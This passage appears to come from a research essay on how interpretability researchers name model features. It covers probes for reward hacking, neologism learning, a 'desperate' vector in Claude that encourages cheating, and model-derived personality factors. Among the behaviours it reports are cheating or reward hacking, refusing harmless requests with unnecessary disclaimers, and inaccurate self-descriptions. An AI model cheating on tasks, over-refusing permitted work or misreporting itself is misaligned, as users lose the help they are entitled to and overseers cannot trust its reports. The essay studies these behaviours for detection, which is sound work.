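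To apply this to reward hacking, researchers could look for features that tend to be active before a model cheats, describe them in words, and train ordinary probes for whatever they find. They could then label new transcripts using only the description and check whether the labels predict cheating. This makes errors easier to catch, but a feature nobody can describe is likely to be left out. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it beforehand, even if it turns out to be familiar. They accept that autoencoders can sometimes work well for known concepts too.

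New words could help with features that are hard to describe. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put the proposal by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim into practice. They add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding on examples of a concept. People can then use the word in a prompt or ask the model what it means. When the researchers trained a word on incorrect answers, the model's explanation began "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They check an explanation by putting it in a prompt and seeing whether the model behaves as it does with the new word. Some explanations contained words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but affected the model in much the same way as the new word.

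Researchers could train a new word on episodes like the one with the database, then ask the model to explain the word. They would not have to choose between "desperate" and "calculating" in advance. But they would still have to decide which episodes belonged together, so they could impose a division even without using an existing word.

Researchers could also name a direction after what it does in the model. "Pursuing a goal with few options left" may describe Claude's "desperate" vector better than an emotion word does, because the cheating that the vector encourages can look calm. The functional name might also keep people from assuming that the model will panic or reason badly, as a desperate person might. But it fits less well when Claude reads desperate emails between other people, because the vector is active even though Claude isn't the one pursuing the goal. A functional name is still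 a theory about the vector, so it needs the same tests as an emotion word.

### The five-factor model of personality

Psychologists have a similar dispute about personality. The five-factor model describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These factors came from the words people use to describe personality, and *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) points out that they may not suit language models. It recommends deriving factors from the language models themselves instead.

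Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried this with 300 questionnaire items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers to the direct questions yielded five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These factors recurred in split halves of the data, and mostly recurred when Contreras left out each developer's models in turn. None had a statistically reliable correlation with the five human factors. But the sample was only 25 models and the largest correlation was 0.53, so the two sets of factors may overlap more than the test could detect.

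Even with the new categories, the questionnaire predicted behaviour poorly. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing on the five factors. The correlation between their ratings and the models' answers about themselves averaged only 0.09, although human and AI raters agreed fairly well with each other (0.51). For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. A poor taxonomy therefore can't be the whole reason that such questionnaires predict behaviour badly. Models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable whichever categories they use. Emotion vectors don't rely on such descriptions, so they avoid this particular problem.

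Factors derived from models can depend on a researcher's choices as much as factors borrowed from people do. Contreras wrote the items to cover 12 kinds of behaviour, which limited the factors that could emerge, much as a list of emotion words limits the vectors. The format also mattered, since direct questions and short scenarios about the same kinds of behaviour ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Testing several schemes against the same behaviour would help, but *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), which uses the five human factors to study language models, acknowledges that it didn't investigate any alternative.
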